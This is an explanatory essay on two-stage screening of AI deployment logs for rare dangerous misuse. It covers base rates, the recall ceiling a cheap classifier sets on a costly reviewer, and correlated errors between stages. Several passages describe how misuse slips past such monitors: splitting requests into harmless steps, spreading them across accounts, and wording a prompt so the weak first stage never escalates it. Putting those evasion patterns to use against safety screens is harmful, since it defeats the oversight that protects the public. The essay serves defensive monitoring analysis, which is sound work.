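# Two-stage screening of AI deployment logs for rare dangerous activity: what the cheap first stage loses

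## Why AI logs are searched in two stages

Two-stage screening is a way to find rare items in a collection too large to examine closely. A cheap first stage, the screen, scores every item and escalates (passes on) those that score above a cutoff. An expensive second stage, the reviewer, judges only those items. Together the two stages form a cascade, and an item counts as found only if both flag it. Search engines rank web pages this way, and hospitals follow a routine mammogram with a biopsy only if the image looks suspicious. Companies that run large AI models use cascades to look for dangerous activity among their users, such as attempts to get help building a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. The screen is typically a small classifier, and the reviewer is typically a large language model or a trained employee.

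The second-stage reviewer never sees what the first-stage screen drops, so the screen's mistakes normally go unnoticed. How much this matters depends on how many dangerous items the screen drops and which ones, and both are hard to find out when dangerous items are very rare.

### What a deployment log holds

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs when other software uses its models through its API. The logs may contain users' prompts, the model's responses and data derived from both, such as classifier outputs. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or the prevention of harm requires it. A model that works as an agent, using tools and taking many steps on its own, produces more material to review. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its public safety report on that model, describes a monitor that covers the model's written reasoning and actions as well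 as the conversation.

AI logs do not include all traffic. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company promises some business customers that it will not keep their prompts or responses after processing a request. Automated checks on that traffic have so far looked at each interaction separately. OpenAI is now testing a system that looks for patterns across related interactions while the customer controls either the storage or the encryption keys. By contrast, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, requires 30 days' retention from business customers who want Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Traffic that was never stored cannot be searched later, and this loss adds to whatever a screen drops.

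### Blocking, searching and measuring

Screening has the least time when a response must be blocked before it does harm. In the system that OpenAI runs on all Astra conversations, fast classifiers first determine whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. Some of them are probes, small classifiers that read the internal activations of the model they monitor (the numbers it computes on the way to a response) with almost no extra computation. If any classifier flags the content, it goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to place the response in a taxonomy of threats and block it if the risk is high. The classifiers that form the screen have an easier task than this reviewer, because they only have to recognize that the subject is biology, not tell a vaccine researcher from a poisoner. That makes high recall more plausible, but the screen will also escalate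 a good deal of ordinary science.

Searching stored logs afterwards is slower but can draw on more context. At Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, authorised employees may review content that a classifier has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern of use, and confirm or correct the flag. They need a secure workstation and a manager's approval to open the prompts, which suggests one reason nobody reviews everything by hand. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier AI developers, justifies later searches in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) on the grounds that a misuser can get past a real-time filter by splitting a request into harmless-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts. Monitoring a user over time may reveal the attempt even if no single prompt trips the filter. Anthropic's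 tool for analysing millions of stored conversations, introduced in Tamkin and colleagues' *Clio* (2024) and since renamed Anthropic Insights, found automated spam generation across multiple accounts.

A company may also want only to measure how common a behaviour is. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to estimate how often Claude risks distorting its users' beliefs, values or actions. They took 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the severity of the rest. The most common severe problem, in which the assistant confirms delusions or supplies fabricated information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Missing a relevant conversation does no direct harm in this kind of work, but it lowers the published rate.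 The screen also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, so the rates do not cover deliberate misuse.

### A worked example

If a company's model handles 10 million conversations a day and 100 of them are dangerous, the prevalence (the share of all items that are truly dangerous) is 0.001%, or one in 100,000. These figures are assumed but plausible. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy, and help with a weapon should be rarer than harassment.

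A stage's recall, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of dangerous conversations it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations it flags. In this example, the screen has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and the reviewer has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The example assumes for now that the two stages err independently, so the reviewer has the same recall and false positive rate on the conversations the screen escalates as it would on all conversations.

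If the reviewer reads everything, it finds 90 of the 100 dangerous conversations and wrongly flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones (0.1%). In the cascade, the screen escalates 90 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, roughly 1% of the traffic. The reviewer then finds 81 of those 90 dangerous conversations (90%) and wrongly flags about 100 of the harmless ones (0.1%). The last column of the table gives precision, the share of flagged items that are dangerous.

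| | Conversations the reviewer reads | Dangerous ones found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | none | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Reviewer on everything | 10,000,000 | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Cascade | about 100,000 | 81 | about 100 | 45% |

Screen recall, the share of dangerous conversations that the screen escalates, is 90%. End-to-end recall, the share that the whole cascade finds, is 81%. Out of every 100 dangerous conversations, the screen drops ten and the reviewer misjudges nine.

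The most visible saving is in computing. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that guarding one Claude model with a smaller one added about 25% to the cost of running it. They calculate the cost of a cascade as the cost of the screen plus *f* times the cost of the reviewer, where *f* is the fraction of harmless items that the screen escalates. They omit dangerous items because these are a negligible part of real traffic; in the example, they are 90 of some 100,000 escalated items. If the screen is a probe that costs 0.1% as much as the guarded model (their illustrative figure), the reviewer costs as much as the model, and *f* is 1%, the cascade costs 1.1% of what the model costs, compared with 100% for full review. In their experiments, putting a good probe in front of a large classifier cut costs more than tenfold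 without a significant loss of performance on their test data.

Cost alone does not force a company to use two stages. OpenAI runs its monitor for misaligned behaviour (actions by the model that its user did not intend) on nearly all of Astra's tool use, and accepts what it calls a "significant compute cost". A company willing to pay could monitor for misuse in the same way, but it would still have the 10,000 false alarms.

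### The base-rate argument

The classic account of that difficulty is a computer security paper, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). It begins with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because among 10,000 people the test flags the one who is sick and about 100 who are healthy. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge a result by the test's accuracy and forget how rare the disease is.

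Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. With prevalence *p*, recall *R* and false positive rate *F*:

precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

When *p* is tiny, 1 − *p* is practically 1, so half of all alerts are real only if *F* is as small as *pR*. In the example, *pR* is nine in a million, so the reviewer's false positive rate of 0.1% is about 110 times too high for half of its alerts to be real. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would lift the precision of full review only from 0.9% to 1.0%, while cutting the false positive rate tenfold would lift it to about 8%.

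Axelsson calculated what share of alerts would be real on a small computer network that logs a million records and suffers two intrusions a day, with each intrusion leaving traces in ten records. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one record in 100,000, 66% of its alerts are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% are real. If it catches every intrusion but raises a false alarm on one record in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%, "by which time no one will care less when the alarm goes off". He had no experiments on security staff to support that point and relied on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships, which suggested that people stop trusting an alarm well before it is wrong that often.

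This psychological argument applies only partly to AI logs, because a language model does not tire of false alarms. But the reviewer's flags still have to lead to some action. If a flag blocks the response, 10,000 false alarms a day interrupt 10,000 legitimate conversations. If each flag goes to an investigator who needs five minutes per case, full review creates enough work for about 105 people on eight-hour days, and the cascade creates enough for two.

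False positives also inflate estimates of how common a behaviour is. In the example, counting the flags from full review would give about 10,090 dangerous conversations when there were 100. A classifier that wrongly rated one conversation in a thousand as severe would produce a rate of 0.1% from its errors alone, more than the 0.076% that Sharma and colleagues report for their most common severe problem. They found that over 95% of their classifier's ratings fell within one severity level of a human's, which is good agreement, but a rate as low as 0.076% needs a much tighter bound on false positives. OpenAI similarly cautions that the labels in its own forecasts may lack precision for rare behaviours.

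The cascade reduces false alarms because both stages must wrongly flag a harmless conversation to produce one. If one stage wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations and the other 0.1%, together they flag one in 100,000, the rate Axelsson demanded. The cascade also lowers recall. If each stage catches 90% of the dangerous conversations it sees, the two together catch 81%. The false-alarm figure also assumes that the stages make errors independently, but a virologist's questions that look alarming to the screen may well look alarming to the reviewer too.

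Axelsson also mentions briefly, and without concern, that when positives are rare, the absence of an alert nearly always means that nothing is wrong, however bad the detector. Elusion is the share of dangerous items among those the screen dropped. In the example it is ten in 9.9 million, or about one in a million. If the screen were useless and dropped all 100 dangerous conversations, elusion would still be only about one in 100,000, and the company could truthfully report that 99.999% of the dropped conversations were harmless. Low elusion can therefore reassure an operator deciding whether to worry about a single log entry that raised no alert, but it is almost no evidence that the screen works. A quick spot check wouldn't provide much evidence either, since a random 10,000 of the dropped conversations in the original example would contain, on average, only 0.01 dangerous ones.

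### Four premises behind trust in a screen

A company that relies on a cascade, and takes a day with few alerts for a safe day, is drawing an inference from four premises:

1. At a cutoff the company can afford, the screen keeps nearly all the dangerous conversations.
2. The dangerous conversations it drops matter little.
3. Someone has measured this on data like the real traffic.
4. It still holds when misuse is spread out, new or adaptive.

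The first premise depends heavily on the word "afford", because any screen can reach 100% recall by escalating everything. In the example, each additional percentage point of harmless traffic escalated sends the reviewer another 100,000 conversations a day, to find at most ten dangerous ones. Improving the reviewer can't recover any dangerous conversations that the screen drops.

OpenAI makes an argument close to the second premise when discussing biological weapons. It is less concerned about a single response slipping past one layer of defence because it expects a misuser to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. This is reasonable if misses are random, since someone who needs the screen to miss ten times in a row will probably fail. The argument is weaker if the wording that gets one question past the screen also works for the next. A dangerous conversation may also score low precisely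 because its writer knows what to leave out, in which case the ten conversations the screen drops could be more dangerous than the 90 it keeps.

Recall does not depend on prevalence, so a test set does not have to contain only one dangerous item per 100,000, but it does need the right dangerous items. Cunningham and colleagues used about 4,000 prompts made by disguising a fixed set of dangerous biological questions, and 2,500 from testers who were trying to break a different set of classifiers. OpenAI tested its GPT-5.6 cascade on borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations supplied by its investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour it had not observed. These are sensible ways to build a hard test, but a conversation from real traffic can be included only after someone or something has noticed it. The test therefore leaves out the real conversations that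 went unnoticed, which are the ones it most needs.

The fourth premise is the hardest to satisfy. OpenAI warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into a harmful whole. In that case, there may be no single dangerous conversation for the screen to keep. New kinds of misuse may also be missed, as happened in a large evaluation of intrusion detectors sponsored by the US military, where Axelsson notes that detection rates "fell sharply" on attacks the systems had not encountered before. People can also adapt to the screen. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an attacker who gets the weak first model to confidently classify a prompt as harmless does not need to fool the strong one, because the prompt never reaches it.

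## The limit a screen sets on everything after it

A reviewer can find only what the screen escalates, so end-to-end recall cannot exceed screen recall. This upper limit is the recall ceiling. To prove it, let *D* be the set of dangerous items, *E* the set the screen escalates and *F* the set the whole cascade flags.

1. The reviewer flags only items it receives, so *F* ⊆ *E*, and therefore *F* ∩ *D* ⊆ *E* ∩ *D*.
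2. Dividing the size of each side by the size of *D* gives end-to-end recall ≤ screen recall.

The proof holds however good the reviewer is. Even a perfect reviewer, which flags every dangerous item it receives and nothing else, only makes the two sides of the inequality equal. In the worked example, the screen escalates 90 of the 100 dangerous conversations. A reviewer with 90% recall finds 81 of those 90, and a perfect reviewer finds all 90.

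A perfect screen in front of the old reviewer would also find 90, so in this example neither stage is worse than the other. But the reviewer's mistakes are easier to fix. All nine are among the 100,000 conversations it read, and the company can afford to have a better model read those again. The screen's ten are among the 9.9 million conversations it dropped because reviewing them all would have cost too much.

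### Multiplying the stages

The arithmetic of longer cascades comes from face detection. A face detector checks about 50,000 windows of an image, at every position and size, and at most a few dozen contain a face. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, built a detector with 38 stages, each of which could reject a window for good. The first stage made two brightness comparisons, such as whether the eyes were darker than the cheeks, and took about 60 processor instructions. They lowered its threshold until it kept every face in their validation set, and it still rejected 60% of the windows without a face.

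In a later journal version, Viola and Jones give the general formulas. If stage *i* passes a share *dᵢ* of the faces that reach it and a share *fᵢ* of the non-faces that reach it, a cascade of *K* stages has

recall = *d₁* × *d₂* × … × *d_K*

false positive rate = *f₁* × *f₂* × … × *f_K*

Their example cascade has ten stages, each with 99% recall and a 30% false positive rate. It wrongly flags only about six non-faces in a million (0.30¹⁰), but its recall is about 90% (0.99¹⁰), so losing 1% of the remaining faces at each stage adds up to missing about one face in ten. Multiplying the rates is exact even when the stages tend to fail on the same faces, because each rate counts only the windows that reach that stage.

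Viola and Jones's first stage had nearly perfect recall because they made it very lenient. In the worked example, a screen that escalated 40% of harmless conversations would send the reviewer 4 million a day instead of 100,000. Such leniency was practical for Viola and Jones because their second stage took only a little more computation than the first, whereas a large language model may take a thousand times more than a probe. An AI company could add more low-compute stages in between. Four stages, each with 99% recall and a 30% false positive rate, would together escalate 0.8% of harmless conversations, slightly less than the single screen in the example, and keep 96% of the dangerous ones instead of 90%. It is less certain that anyone can build the third and fourth stages, because the harmless conversations that get through the early stages are the ones that are hard to tell from dangerous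 ones. Viola and Jones found that at a given recall, deeper stages have higher false positive rates.

Ordinary training also produces the wrong classifier for a first stage, because it minimises total errors and counts a missed face the same as a false alarm. Viola and Jones, in *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, penalised missed faces more heavily than false alarms. Raising the weight of the faces once, before training, did little because the first round used up the extra weight. Spreading the extra weight over all the rounds cut false positives at 99% recall by about 20% compared with the simpler method.

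### Cascades in search and recommendation

Search engines face the same tension, because better ranking functions are slower. *A Cascade Ranking Model For Efficient Ranked Retrieval* (Wang, Lin and Metzler, 2011) addresses this with a series of ranking functions, each using more computation than the last and applied to fewer documents. According to *Optimizing Compound Retrieval Systems* (2025), almost every ranking model of the past decade runs inside a cascade of this kind. In search, the screen is called a "retriever" and the reviewer a "reranker", because it reorders the documents that the retriever passes on. Researchers call the recall ceiling the "bounded recall" problem (*Reproducing Adaptive Reranking for Reasoning-Intensive IR*, 2026).

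Zhaohui Wang (2026), in *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking*, turned the ceiling into a theorem about ranking scores. The setting is an online shop that tries to predict a customer's next choice. A cheap method picks 100 candidates from the catalogue, and a language model reorders them. The score, NDCG@10, is 1 if the item the customer really chose comes first, less if it comes lower in the top ten, and 0 if it is not there. For any reranker that only reorders what it receives,

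average NDCG@10 ≤ Recall@|*W*|

where *W* is the list of candidates the reranker actually reads and Recall@|*W*| is the share of customers whose item is on that list. Customers whose item is missing score 0 and everyone else scores at most 1, so the average cannot exceed the share whose item is present. Wang concedes that nobody will find this surprising and defends the theorem for the numbers it yields.

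On the Amazon Movies data, with 53,709 items in the catalogue, the 100 candidates included the right item for only 2.95% of customers. No reranker that reads all 100 can therefore average more than 0.0295. The language model Wang tested scored 0.0067. When Wang added the right item to the candidate list beforehand, as some published evaluations do, the same model scored 0.1039, so the artificial test overstated its performance about fifteenfold. An AI company makes a similar mistake if it tests its reviewer on known dangerous conversations without first running them through the screen. Such a test measures the reviewer's recall but doesn't account for the conversations the screen would have dropped.

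The ceiling depends on what the reviewer reads, which can be less than what the screen escalates. Most of Wang's language models read only the first 30 of the 100 candidates, and the right item was among those 30 for about 1.1% of Movies customers. If a screen escalates 100,000 conversations and the reviewer reads only 60,000 before the company deletes the logs, the ceiling is the share of all dangerous conversations that are among those 60,000.

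Wang also tried larger models, up to 671 billion parameters, and none significantly beat the first stage's own ordering on the main datasets. This would be a strong argument for spending money on the screen rather than the reviewer, but the result comes from screens that kept between 2% and 19% of the right items, and Wang does not extend it to better screens. Predicting someone's next film is also much harder than telling whether a conversation is about pathogens. The inequality applies to AI logs unchanged, but the figures provide little evidence about them.

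### Why cheap stages miss

The oldest kind of screen matches words. BM25, a standard search formula, scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. It does badly when the searcher and the document use different vocabulary. *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) studies searches by people who have forgotten the name of what they want to find. With their original descriptions as queries, the right document was among the first 1,000 results only 49% of the time. A word-based screen would have the same trouble with a user who describes a toxin without naming it.

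Matching topics instead of words helps with synonyms, but it fails when an item matters for a reason other than its topic. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,936 requests whose proper answer depends on something the user revealed in an earlier, unrelated conversation. For instance, the right workout routine depends on the user's age, which may have come up in a chat about something else. On the hardest requests, a standard similarity search over 200 past conversations put a relevant one in its top five only 0.67% of the time. This is close to a worst case, because the relevant conversations were chosen for being dissimilar to the request and the irrelevant ones for being similar. Misuse can have the same structure, though. A question about fermentation equipment may be alarming only because of what the user said about their plans a week before.

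Topic matching usually relies on an embedding model, which turns each text into one vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. This takes little compute because the system computes each document's vector once and then only compares vectors, while a reranker has to read the query and the document together. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026) explains that when a document with several themes is compressed into one vector, the dominant themes dilute the details. The vector for a three-hour programming session with one question about disabling a plant's safety system would mostly reflect programming.

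These misses follow patterns. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that embedding models have blind spots for particular entities, and that a small classifier can predict which ones. If screens for misuse behave similarly, a user whose subject falls in a blind spot will get past the screen repeatedly.

### Whether the limits of embeddings apply to a fixed target

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that some failures are unavoidable if the vectors are too short. Suppose a collection has *n* documents, and for every possible set of *k* documents there should be some query that ranks exactly those *k* on top, with a gap of at least 2γ between their scores and all the others. The number of dimensions *d* (the length of the vectors) must then satisfy

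*d* ≥ ln C(*n*, *k*) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of different sets of *k* documents. The proof is a packing argument. Each set needs its own query vector, the score gap forces any two query vectors to lie at least 2γ apart, and a space with few dimensions has room for only so many points at that distance. With 10 million documents and γ = 0.1, sets of 100 require at least 521 dimensions and sets of 1,000 at least 4,257. The largest embeddings in research use have around 4,096.

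Weller and colleagues also built a deliberately simple test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short texts about what people like, and queries such as "who likes apples?", each with two right answers. Leading embedding models found fewer than 20% of the right answers in their top 100. They still made mistakes on a version with only 46 texts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading all 46 at once, answered all 1,000 queries correctly. BM25 came close to a perfect score on the full test because the queries and texts use the same words. When the researchers replaced the liked items with synonyms in the small version, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while one embedding model's score fell by 38.9%.

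Later work disputes why the embedding models failed on LIMIT, and short vectors are probably not the main cause. Weller and colleagues themselves found that 12 dimensions are enough for the 46 texts if a computer can choose the vectors freely, and the models they tested had over a thousand. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) proves that the best possible embeddings need a dimension that grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy* (2026) finds that embedding models often perform far below what their document vectors would allow on realistic benchmarks too, and attributes much of the difficulty to learning.

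The theorem places almost no limit on a screen with one fixed target. It applies to a system that must be able to pick out *every* possible set of documents, depending on the query, whereas a misuse screen has to pick out one set, the dangerous conversations. With a single set, the logarithm in the formula is zero and the bound disappears. In principle, the screen needs only one number per conversation, a score for how dangerous it is. Even a hundred separate policies would need only about a hundred numbers per conversation, one score for each policy.

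If a company trains its screen on top of general-purpose embeddings, the screen can use only the information those embeddings preserve, which nobody selected with weapons in mind. The target can also change. An investigator might search last month's stored vectors for a new combination, such as people asking about both crop-dusting drones and a particular fungus. Weller and colleagues had this kind of open-ended query in mind, but they cannot predict which combinations will fail, and their theorem does not cover systems that are allowed a few mistakes, as any practical screen is.

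### A score threshold and a top-*k* cutoff

A company can set the screen's cutoff as a score or as a place in the ranking. A score threshold escalates every conversation that scores above, say, 0.8. A top-*k* cutoff escalates the day's *k* highest-scoring conversations, whatever their scores. The two can select the same conversations on any one day, but as traffic grows, the threshold usually escalates more conversations while the top-*k* cutoff still escalates *k*.

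Suppose the company in the worked example escalates its top 100,000 conversations each day, and a dangerous conversation ranks 80,000th. If traffic doubles and the mix of conversations stays the same, twice as many conversations score higher than this one. It now ranks about 160,000th, so the screen drops it even though its score is the same.

The table extends the example. It assumes throughout that one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, and that the scores of harmless and dangerous conversations follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that the screen starts with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

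| Conversations a day | Dangerous ones | Screen recall, top 100,000 | Dangerous ones dropped, top 100,000 | Conversations escalated, fixed threshold | Dangerous ones dropped, fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100 | 90% | 10 | 100,000 | 10 |
| 20 million | 200 | 85% | 30 | 200,000 | 20 |
| 40 million | 400 | 79% | 85 | 400,000 | 40 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 70% | 300 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

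With the fixed threshold, recall stays at 90% but the reviewer's workload grows tenfold, while the top-*k* cutoff keeps the workload the same and lets recall fall to 70%. The decline is easy to overlook because the reviewer still receives 100,000 conversations a day and finds more dangerous ones than before (about 700 reach it, up from 90). A rush of harmless but high-scoring conversations, for example from biology students before an exam, would have the same effect for a few days.

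A published figure such as "recall at 100" means little without the size of the collection. Wang notes that picking 100 items at random would achieve 7.1% recall in Amazon's Beauty catalogue, which has 1,416 items, and 0.19% in Movies. A threshold protects recall only if the review budget can grow with traffic. Otherwise a queue builds up, and if the reviewer takes the highest scores first and never reaches the rest, the threshold becomes a top-*k* cutoff in practice.

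### Reopening the search

The main exception to the ceiling is a cascade that uses the reviewer's finds to go back to items the screen dropped. The older form is relevance feedback, in which the system writes a new query from documents the reviewer confirmed and searches again. An AI company could do something similar by retraining its screen on confirmed cases and rescoring the stored logs. A variant called pseudo-relevance feedback skips the reviewer and assumes that the top results are relevant. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues decided against using it to find forgotten names because the first results were so often wrong that the new query would have been based on the wrong documents.

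*Adaptive Re-Ranking with a Corpus Graph* (MacAvaney, Tonellotto and Macdonald, 2022) uses the reviewer's scores to choose which documents it reads next. Before any query arrives, the method links each document to the eight most similar ones, forming a "corpus graph". The reviewer scores the first 16 documents in the screen's ranking, then 16 of their neighbours, starting with the neighbours of the highest-scoring documents. These neighbours can include documents the screen never returned. The reviewer keeps alternating between the ranking and the graph until it has used up its budget, and can reach neighbours of neighbours.

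They tested this on two sets of questions over 8.8 million web passages, nearly as many items as a day's traffic in the worked example. With BM25 as the screen and a budget of 1,000 passages per question, recall rose from 0.755 to 0.846 on the first set and from 0.805 to about 0.9 on the second. The method recovered more than a third of what BM25 had missed on the first set, without increasing the number of passages reviewed. The strongest screen they tried already had a recall of 0.872 on that set, and the method raised it to 0.896 at best. Building the better of their two graphs took about three hours on one graphics card.

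In the worked example, the reviewer flags about 181 conversations a day, 81 of them dangerous. Reading eight neighbours of each flagged conversation would add fewer than 1,500 to the 100,000 it already reads. The original proof still holds if *E* stands for everything the reviewer reads, however it got there, so each dangerous conversation among the added neighbours raises the ceiling. If someone sends thirty versions of the same request and the screen drops four of them, the other 26 will probably lead the reviewer to those four.

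The method relies on the clustering hypothesis, which holds that similar documents tend to be relevant to the same requests. MacAvaney and colleagues checked this on their own data. Among passages that people had judged for the same question, the nearest neighbour of a perfectly relevant passage was also perfectly relevant about three-quarters of the time. That rate is unlikely to hold in AI logs, where the nearest neighbours of a poisoner's question are mostly questions from toxicologists. The graph generally helped most when its similarity measure differed from the screen's, presumably because a graph built on the same measure misses many of the same documents.

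Following neighbours can also lead the reviewer to the wrong documents. In *Adaptive Retrieval for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used questions that don't resemble the documents containing their answers. For example, one person asks whether they can reuse the water that collects under their plant pots, and the useful document explains why such water is harmful. On these questions, a system that followed the neighbours of its top results scored 10.1 out of 100 on a ranking measure, while plain BM25 without any reviewer scored 14.5. When the first results are irrelevant, following their neighbours leads further from the useful document. Kim and colleagues reached 24.7 by having the reviewer write out the steps of an answer and look for documents that support the most important step.

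Reopening the search also takes time, so it suits stored logs better than real-time blocking, where the user already has the response by the time a neighbour leads the reviewer back to that conversation. It also needs a first find. If the screen drops every conversation of some new kind, the reviewer has no example to start from, and the graph leads to more of what the reviewer already catches.

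## How the errors of screen and reviewer combine

With only two stages, the multiplication rule that Viola and Jones used for face detection becomes

end-to-end recall = screen recall × reviewer's recall on the dangerous items it receives

Companies don't usually know the second factor, which is the reviewer's recall on the dangerous conversations that the screen escalates. An ordinary test set measures the reviewer's recall on dangerous conversations in general. Recall on the escalated ones may be higher or lower, depending on which ones the screen drops.

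Suppose the screen has 90% recall, as before, and a reviewer that read everything would catch 80 of the day's 100 dangerous conversations. The screen drops ten of the 100, but a dropped conversation reduces the number found only if the reviewer would have caught it. If the reviewer would have caught *x* of the ten, the cascade finds 80 − *x*.

The reviewer has 20 misses of its own, enough to include all ten of the dropped conversations or none of them. So *x* can be anything from 0 to 10, and end-to-end recall can be anything from 70% to 80%. If the two stages err independently, the reviewer would have caught eight of the ten, and end-to-end recall is 72%. In general, if *S* is the screen's recall and *R* is the reviewer's recall on all dangerous items,

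*S* + *R* − 1 ≤ end-to-end recall ≤ the smaller of *S* and *R*

Recall is at its lower limit when the two stages never miss the same conversation, because their misses then add up. If *S* + *R* is less than 1, the lower limit is zero. Recall is at its upper limit when the stage that misses more conversations would also miss every conversation the other stage misses.

| Overlap between the misses | Found by the cascade | Dropped, reviewer would have caught | Dropped, reviewer would have missed | Reviewer's recall on what it receives |
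|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 10 | 0 | 78% |
| As much as chance predicts | 72 | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Complete | 80 | 0 | 10 | 89% |

In the bottom row, screening loses nothing compared with full review by the present reviewer, which would find the same 80 conversations. With a perfect reviewer, full review would find all 100 and the cascade 90, so screening would lose ten in every row. If a company has its reviewer read some dropped conversations and the reviewer finds nothing, the screen may be good, or the two stages may have the same blind spots. The last column is misleading in the same way, because a company that tests its reviewer only on escalated conversations gets the best figure, 89%, when the blind spots overlap completely.

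The screen and the reviewer are probably most likely to miss the same cases when misuse is well disguised. *Errors in visual search*, a study of people looking for targets in images, found that misses were almost random when the target was clearly visible, while people missed more of the faint targets consistently. If the same holds for text, a second reader will often catch a blatant request that the first missed, but both are likely to miss a carefully worded one.

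### A second opinion that repeats the first

Overlapping errors do much more damage among harmless conversations. With the earlier false positive rates of 1% for the screen and 0.1% for the reviewer, the screen wrongly escalates 100,000 conversations a day, and a reviewer that read everything would wrongly flag 10,000. The cascade raises a false alarm only for conversations in both groups. If the errors are independent, there are 100 false alarms a day, but the same rates allow up to 10,000. That would be a hundredfold increase, whereas recall in the example could move by only ten percentage points.

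Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, explain this with likelihood ratios. A test's likelihood ratio is its recall divided by its false positive rate, and it gives the factor by which a positive result multiplies the odds that an item is dangerous. If two tests err independently, their ratios multiply:

odds after both flags = odds before × Λ₁ × Λ₂

Noumi and colleagues give an example from automated attacks on AI models, where a program decides which attacks succeeded. A scorer that looks for telltale phrases flags 90% of the successful attacks and 30% of the failed ones, so the ratio of the two rates is 3. If one attack in 20 succeeds, only 14% of the scorer's flags are correct. A language model then checks the flagged attacks and keeps the flag on 85% of the successful ones and 10% of the failed ones. Its ratio is 8.5, and adding it raises precision to 57%. These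 figures are calculated from assumed rates. Noumi and colleagues present the cascade as the only cheap fix for a noisy scorer, but in their example it also lowers recall from 90% to 76.5%.

The gain shrinks if the reviewer tends to repeat the screen's mistakes. Noumi and colleagues represent this tendency with a mixing parameter ρ, which runs from 0 for independent judgement to 1 for pure repetition. At ρ = 1 the reviewer's likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so its flag adds no information. The simplest formula with this property assumes that the reviewer copies the screen on a share ρ of everything it receives and judges the rest independently, with recall *R* and false positive rate *F*:

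Λ₂(ρ) = (ρ + (1 − ρ)*R*) / (ρ + (1 − ρ)*F*)

The table applies it to the example.

| Share of verdicts copied (ρ) | Reviewer's likelihood ratio | Dangerous ones found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 72 | 100 | 42% |
| 1% | 73 | 72 | about 1,100 | 6% |
| 10% | 8 | 74 | about 10,100 | 0.7% |
| 100% | 1 | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |

If a reviewer has a false positive rate of 0.1% on its own, copying just one in a hundred of the screen's verdicts multiplies its false alarms by eleven. The lower the reviewer's own false positive rate, the more the same amount of copying multiplies its false alarms.

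Noumi and colleagues recommend a reviewer that differs meaningfully from the screen, such as one that uses another provider's model, a different kind of evidence, or a fixed rule about something the first model can't fake. They consider two prompts to the same model to be one detector with a longer delay. Their advice helps reduce false alarms, but a reviewer with different blind spots would also have caught more of the dangerous conversations that the screen drops, so screening loses more. Ideally, the two would flag the same dangerous conversations but different harmless ones. A company therefore has to check the overlap separately for dangerous and harmless conversations, and harmless ones are much easier to collect in large numbers.

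A reviewer may also fail to reach a verdict. Noumi and colleagues evaluated PyRIT, a tool for automated attacks on AI models, and found that when it could not score an attempt, it recorded a failed attack. This happened, for example, when the provider blocked the response or when the response hedged while partly complying, and the attack was often working in these cases. A reviewer of AI logs could have the same problem if it refuses to discuss a pathogen or if a conversation is too long for it. If it returns no verdict on 10% of the dangerous conversations it receives and the software counts these as harmless, end-to-end recall in the example falls from 72% to about 65%. Noumi and colleagues would record "unscoreable" as a separate result, so that these cases can at least be counted.

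### Requiring both tests or either one

Doctors who combine two tests can require both to be positive, which is serial testing, or act if either one is, which is parallel testing. For independent errors, with recalls *R₁* and *R₂* and false positive rates *F₁* and *F₂*, the results are:

| | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Serial (both positive) | *R₁* × *R₂* | *F₁* × *F₂* |
| Parallel (either positive) | 1 − (1 − *R₁*)(1 − *R₂*) | 1 − (1 − *F₁*)(1 − *F₂*) |

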